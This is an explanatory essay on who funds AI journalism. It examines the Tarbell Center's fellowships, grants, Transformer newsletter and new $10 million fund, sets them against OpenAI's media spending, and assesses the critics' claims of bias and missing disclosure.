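Matthew Adelstein, the blogger who had called Weiss-Blatt's picture of the field too sinister, went through the article almost line by line in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*. Many of his corrections are right and easy to check. The Post said effective altruists regard foreign aid as inefficient, but they were among the loudest opponents of the American aid cuts. It also said they believe unchecked AI "will destroy us all". Adelstein replied that the movement's founders, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 2% and 10% respectively.

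Adelstein was less persuasive about the journalists. He wrote that whether there are 80 "depends a bit on how you count things", and that it wouldn't matter if there were, since newsrooms also employ vegetarians, Mormons and Sikhs. But no vegetarian foundation chooses reporters, pays their salaries and places them on the food desk. The objection to Tarbell is that an outside body pays for coverage of the subject its donors care about, which is separate from a reporter's private beliefs. He was more persuasive in replying that the Post hadn't uncovered anything, because the funding was already public.

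### OpenAI's own spending on media

OpenAI pays for a good deal of journalism itself. Tofel calls it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and puts its cash grants to newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, nearly the same as everything Tarbell has received since 2022. (He discloses that two of the organisations passing on the money are occasional clients of his.)

One of them is the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* describes a fellowship that superficially resembles Tarbell's. OpenAI and Microsoft together provided $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits for their software, and the first five newsrooms each got $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years. However, these fellows work on projects such as a search tool for the Philadelphia Inquirer's archive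 and advertising analysis at the Seattle Times, rather than covering AI companies. The institute has since expanded the programme with further support from OpenAI, according to a notice on its *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight*.

The other is the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. OpenAI gave it $5 million plus software credits in 2023 and later promised another $5 million, with $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The first deal led to grants for 31 news organisations. OpenAI has also helped Axios itself open in several American cities.

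In April 2026 the company went further and bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) gives the reported price as "low hundreds of millions", several times what Tarbell has ever raised. As with Tarbell's fellowships, the payer expects to benefit from journalism it promises not to control. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the contract guarantees the show's editorial independence, and that the more independent people believe it to be, "the more effective it's going to be". Tarbell's operations director had made a similar argument about its fellows, saying that openly pushing a line would defeat the purpose.

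OpenAI evidently accepts that journalists can take money from an interested party such as itself and stay independent, which makes it hard for the company to object to Tarbell's model on principle. Owning TBPN, a show that covers its industry, is also a more direct form of influence than anything Tarbell's donors have done at NBC. OpenAI's local news grants are less direct because most of the money pays for software and business projects, though Tofel suspects the company also hopes they will soften attitudes to regulation.

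A donor to the reporter's employer appeared in the NBC story, and NBC hadn't told its readers about the connection. The complaint was about that omission, not the whole model, and OpenAI's spending on newsrooms doesn't answer it. Axios ended its article on the American Journalism Project grant with a note about its own deals with OpenAI, and NBC's readers should have had that kind of disclosure from the start.

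## Transformer and the grants: journalism that Tarbell publishes or chooses

A fellow at NBC News answers to NBC's editors, but Tarbell is more directly involved in the journalism its other programmes support. It publishes Transformer, chooses individual stories for its reporting grants, and since October 2026 has also chosen whole teams and shows to support.

| Programme | What Tarbell chooses | Who edits the work |
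|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | The journalist | The host newsroom |
| Reporting grants | The story and the journalist | The outlet that runs the story |
| Institutional grants | The team, show or series | The recipient |
| Transformer | Tarbell is the publisher | Transformer's own editors |

### Transformer and its declared view

Transformer started as a weekly newsletter by Shakeel Hashim, who was also Tarbell's grants director. In Filan's *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview from shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Hashim said he wanted to cover each week's AI news more fully than other newsletters did. He also wanted to write up good arguments that people in the field had mostly made in conversation. Early on, he reported on the lobbying against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and helped write a piece about "very misleading claims" that the venture capital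 firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li had made about the bill.

Transformer now has about five staff. According to Transformer, Hashim used to be an editor at the Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. His managing editor came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian, and his opinion editor once ran the New York Times' DealBook. Coefficient Giving is the main funder, and Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship.

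Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* begins with its staff's view that there is "a non-negligible chance" that society is close to building transformative AI, meaning tools powerful enough to reshape society radically, and that this could bring large risks. The staff don't claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen. They cover AI "through that lens" but promise to publish people who disagree.

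In its standards, Transformer also promises independence from Tarbell and from the funders, who have no part in choosing stories and don't review them. The promise about Tarbell is harder to trust, because Hashim, Transformer's editor, sits on Tarbell's leadership team, and Tarbell calls Transformer "an in-house publication" in its fundraising. The editor of a host newsroom, by contrast, is not one of Tarbell's managers and can disagree with them.

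Transformer promises a disclosure whenever it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. That is a clearer commitment than Tarbell gets from host newsrooms, but as worded it doesn't cover other groups the funders support or companies they have invested in. Transformer could quote the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, or report on Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early, without a disclosure. This gap matters because these groups and companies probably appear in AI news far more often than Coefficient Giving does.

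Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not report directly on that company. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about a possible conflict, and the editor decides whether to tell readers.

Stating a view openly answers the charge of concealment but does not settle the charge of bias. Transformer's readers know its editors' views, as the readers of a socialist or free-market magazine do. But many people encounter its reporting second-hand, through the New York Times, Politico and other outlets that have cited it, and they probably haven't read the standards page. Declaring a view also doesn't change which stories the editors pick. Hashim looked hard at the lobbying against SB 1047, and a critic would want to know whether he looked as hard at the groups that backed it.

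The view is fairly mild. Hashim told Filan that reporters' scepticism about human-level AI was "very justified", because technologists had so often oversold their products. He wanted journalists to treat human-level AI as a hypothetical and ask what it would mean for the economy or for politics. The donors' money seems unlikely to have given him this view, since he had already worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism. More likely, he already shared some of the donors' concerns, and their money let him hire staff and publish more.

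### What the reporting grants pay for

Tarbell launched its reporting grants in 2024 for experienced freelance and staff journalists. The largest grant rose from $15,000 in August 2025 to $20,000 by January 2026. The money can pay for a reporter's time, travel, data and other costs. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* says that successful applicants may need a letter of interest from an editor before Tarbell pays them. An outside editor can therefore still turn the story down.

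The topics that Tarbell invites have changed in much the same way as its description of the ideal fellow. In 2024 Hashim put "AI harms" first when he listed what the grants were for. Tarbell's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, an appeal to donors, promised reporting on "current & future harms from frontier models", the most advanced systems. The August 2025 call in Roush's *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* still mentioned "potential harms", next to policy, military use and explanations of how AI works. By June 2026 the word had gone from the headings. Roush's *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* gives six areas:

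- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in government and militaries
- effects on labour
- developments in China

These don't require a gloomy conclusion, but none is about what AI does for medicine, science or schools, so a reporter with that kind of story would have to present it as an explainer. Tarbell's suggested stories for early 2026 included how companies test models for safety, AI's environmental footprint, and how public beliefs about AI compare with what it can do. The judges were to consider how well a story would help the public understand AI's "risks, opportunities, and societal implications", along with the story's likely audience, the applicant's experience and the budget.

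The panel for that round, which closed on March 8, 2026, had five journalists: Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI, Sharon Weinberger of the Wall Street Journal, Scott Rosenberg, formerly of Axios, and Hashim. Hashim helps run Tarbell, so the word "independent" fits him less well than the other four. According to Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, Tarbell's staff also make the final decision when the judges disagree.

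### The claim of $7,600 a story

Dossier's headline figure is that Tarbell pays journalists "better than $7,600" on average for every article it funds. Dossier attributes the figure to Tarbell's public accounting but doesn't show the calculation.

The figure is plausible, since it falls well between the smallest and largest grants. It also fits a total in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a news item that Abu-Fadel edited from an AI draft. The item puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years, enough for about 53 stories at $7,600 each. It counts programmes for early-career journalists in that total, which can't be right if they include the fellowship, because the 2025 class's stipends alone probably came to more than that. The total makes more sense if it covers only the reporting grants.

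At the lowest salary Tarbell offered its 2026 fellows, $7,600 covers about six weeks of a reporter's time if none of it goes to travel or data, though calling the money a payment per article makes it sound like a fee for a few days' writing. That is generous for freelance journalism, but not a strange amount for an investigation. Dossier also says the money buys coverage that treats AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse", but it doesn't examine any of the funded stories.

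Dossier is also inconsistent about disclosure. It begins with a reader finding a credit for Tarbell's grant at the end of an article, but ends by claiming that readers have "no way of knowing" why the story exists. The fair complaint is that the credit doesn't name Tarbell's donors, as Tofel's rule about intermediaries would require.

Some of Tarbell's supporters describe the grants in ways that don't help it. In a mostly favourable review that appears on Manifund, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Tarbell's people "also sponsor article placement", which he thought was reasonably priced. Placement is a public relations term for getting a client's message into the press. Under the application rules, by contrast, the journalist proposes the story and an editor at another organisation has to want it. But Mowshowitz was advising donors, and his wording suggests that at least some supporters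 see the grants as a way to get certain articles published.

### How choosing stories shapes coverage

The critics' best argument is that Tarbell influences coverage by choosing whom to fund, even if nobody interferes with a draft. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger on learning and technology, responded to Tarbell's talk of a firewall by pointing out that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence" in choosing its fellows. Downes overstated the Future of Life Institute's small part in funding Tarbell, but the argument holds whoever the donor is. Dossier applies it to the grants, arguing that an organisation that decides which pitches get thousands of dollars has used editorial power before the articles are written.

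To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose Tarbell gets 100 pitches, half of them about harms from AI, and funds 20, 15 of them about harms. Suppose also that the outlets involved would have run 1,000 other stories about AI that year, half of them about harms.

| Invented figures | On harms | On other subjects | Share on harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Funded stories | 15 | 5 | 75% |
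| All AI stories without the grants | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| All AI stories with the grants | 515 | 505 | 50.5% |

A pitch about harms had a 30% chance of success, compared with 10% for any other pitch. If Tarbell had picked the winners at random, it would have funded 15 or more harm stories only about once in 90 tries. So the judges' choices strongly tilted the funded stories toward harms, although nobody changed the text of any story.

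Such a result could still have an innocent explanation, because the pitches about harms might have been better or more attractive to large outlets, which the judges are supposed to favour. Testing this would require comparing the rejected pitches with the successful ones, preferably by having outside editors score both without knowing which had won. That comparison would still miss the effect of the call for pitches. Journalists read the call before they write, so one that asks for stories about harms will attract more of them, and even a fair panel would then choose more of them.

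In the last two rows of the table, a strong tilt in 20 stories moves the total by half a percentage point, and by less if some of those stories would have appeared anyway. So the grants can't explain an alarmed tone in AI coverage as a whole, if there is one. Their effect would be easier to find in long investigations. If the same outlets ran only 60 of those a year without Tarbell, half of them about harms, 20 funded ones with the same tilt would raise the share on harms from 50% to 56%. Lawmakers and other reporters also tend to pick up investigations more than other stories.

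Other funders have preferences too. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists in covering AI. The stated purpose is to turn policy debates towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios", which is close to the opposite of what Tarbell's donors worry about. Ford states its preference more bluntly than Tarbell does in its calls. Anyone who thinks Tarbell's choices compromise the journalism it funds should probably say the same about Ford's. The difference is mostly in how concentrated the funding is, since a newsroom that dislikes one funder's priorities can go elsewhere only if several funders have money to spend on AI.

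Crosson told Tani that the institutional fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, which suggests he thought the earlier programmes were too narrow. The fund's published priorities include "AI's transformative potential", a subject missing from the reporting grants, although a story about potential could be hopeful or frightening. A better sign of variety would be grants for work that Tarbell's donors would dislike, such as an investigation of the groups that Coefficient Giving funds to influence AI policy.

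### The $10 million fund and the NPR grants

The full $10 million of the October 2026 fund would be about 25 times the earlier $400,000. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell plans to make grants of $50,000 to $500,000 and may make a few of several million. According to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, the money can pay for reporting teams, investigative units, series and new media companies. The priorities include AI companies, AI incidents, lobbying and campaign finance, policy in America and Europe, China, and jobs. Recipients make all editorial decisions.

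Grants for hiring newsroom staff give Tarbell less control over individual stories than the reporting grants do, because it doesn't approve each story. But the recipient has more to lose. A newsroom that has hired three people with a grant has to find their salaries elsewhere if Tarbell doesn't renew it, whereas a freelancer who falls out with Tarbell loses one project. Editors might therefore hesitate to annoy Tarbell even if it promised never to interfere and kept that promise.

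The first two grants were $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a video podcast, and $250,000 to NPR's "Power and Influence" team. The podcast's grant is bigger than Abu-Fadel's figure for everything Tarbell had given before, and nearly as big as Ford's grant to train 1,000 journalists.

The hosts of "Machine Gods," which several reports call an NPR show, have their own company. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) explained that he and Kevin Roose had founded Machine Gods Media after making the podcast Hard Fork at the New York Times, and that NPR was their partner. NPR (2026) announced the partnership on September 16, almost three weeks before Tani reported the grant. Roush also lists "Machine Gods" separately from NPR's team, so the $480,000 apparently supports the hosts' venture rather than NPR's newsroom. If so, the promise that recipients control their own work would mostly protect the two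 journalists who own the company.

Tarbell had little need to tell Newton and Roose what to cover. Newton wrote that Hard Fork had questioned AI executives about safety from the beginning, and Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot is one of the stories Weiss-Blatt blames for the panic of 2023. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), the first episode was partly about misbehaving AI agents, and for the second, the hosts invited two safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Tarbell's donors care about these subjects, but they were also big news that autumn. The hosts call their approach "AI realism". They say they take warnings of catastrophe from AI company employees seriously but have "always resisted being doomer journalists", because coverage that offers only panic leaves people hopeless.

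Roose told Tani that Newton had earlier worked with Tarbell through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. This testimony is useful, but Roose's show had just received money from Tarbell, and he has lectured to its fellows. His account concerns Newton's past work at Platformer, not "Machine Gods", and it addresses interference, while Downes and Dossier are complaining about selection.

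The dates don't support an accusation over Newton's place on the panel for reporting grants, though it looks awkward next to this award. Newton was a judge for the round that closed in March 2026, when Hard Fork was still running and the largest grant was $20,000. The institutional fund became public seven months later, and there is no sign that Newton helped to choose its recipients. The overlap does show that Tarbell gave its largest known journalism grant to people it already knew. Tarbell named the first two recipients as it opened applications to everyone else, with a deadline of December 11, so neither had competed in the open round. The announcement doesn't explain how Tarbell picked them.

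Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as Newton tells readers at the top of his column. This connection also bears on the critics' suspicions about the company. Transformer's rules would probably keep a reporter in that position from covering Anthropic directly. Tarbell doesn't impose those rules on the people it funds, and it would be hard to do so while leaving editorial decisions to them. Listeners to "Machine Gods" have to rely on the hosts to disclose both the relationship and the grant.

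The smaller NPR grant may be the better test of Tarbell's independence. At the salaries Tarbell offers its 2027 fellows, $250,000 would pay for two or three reporters for a year, and the team is to use it to cover AI's ties to politics, money and power. That subject includes Tarbell's donors. Coefficient Giving funds groups that work on AI policy, and Dossier describes Moskovitz as one of the country's largest Democratic donors. If NPR's reporters investigate that spending as closely as they investigate OpenAI's, they will also have to tell their audience who helped pay for the reporting.
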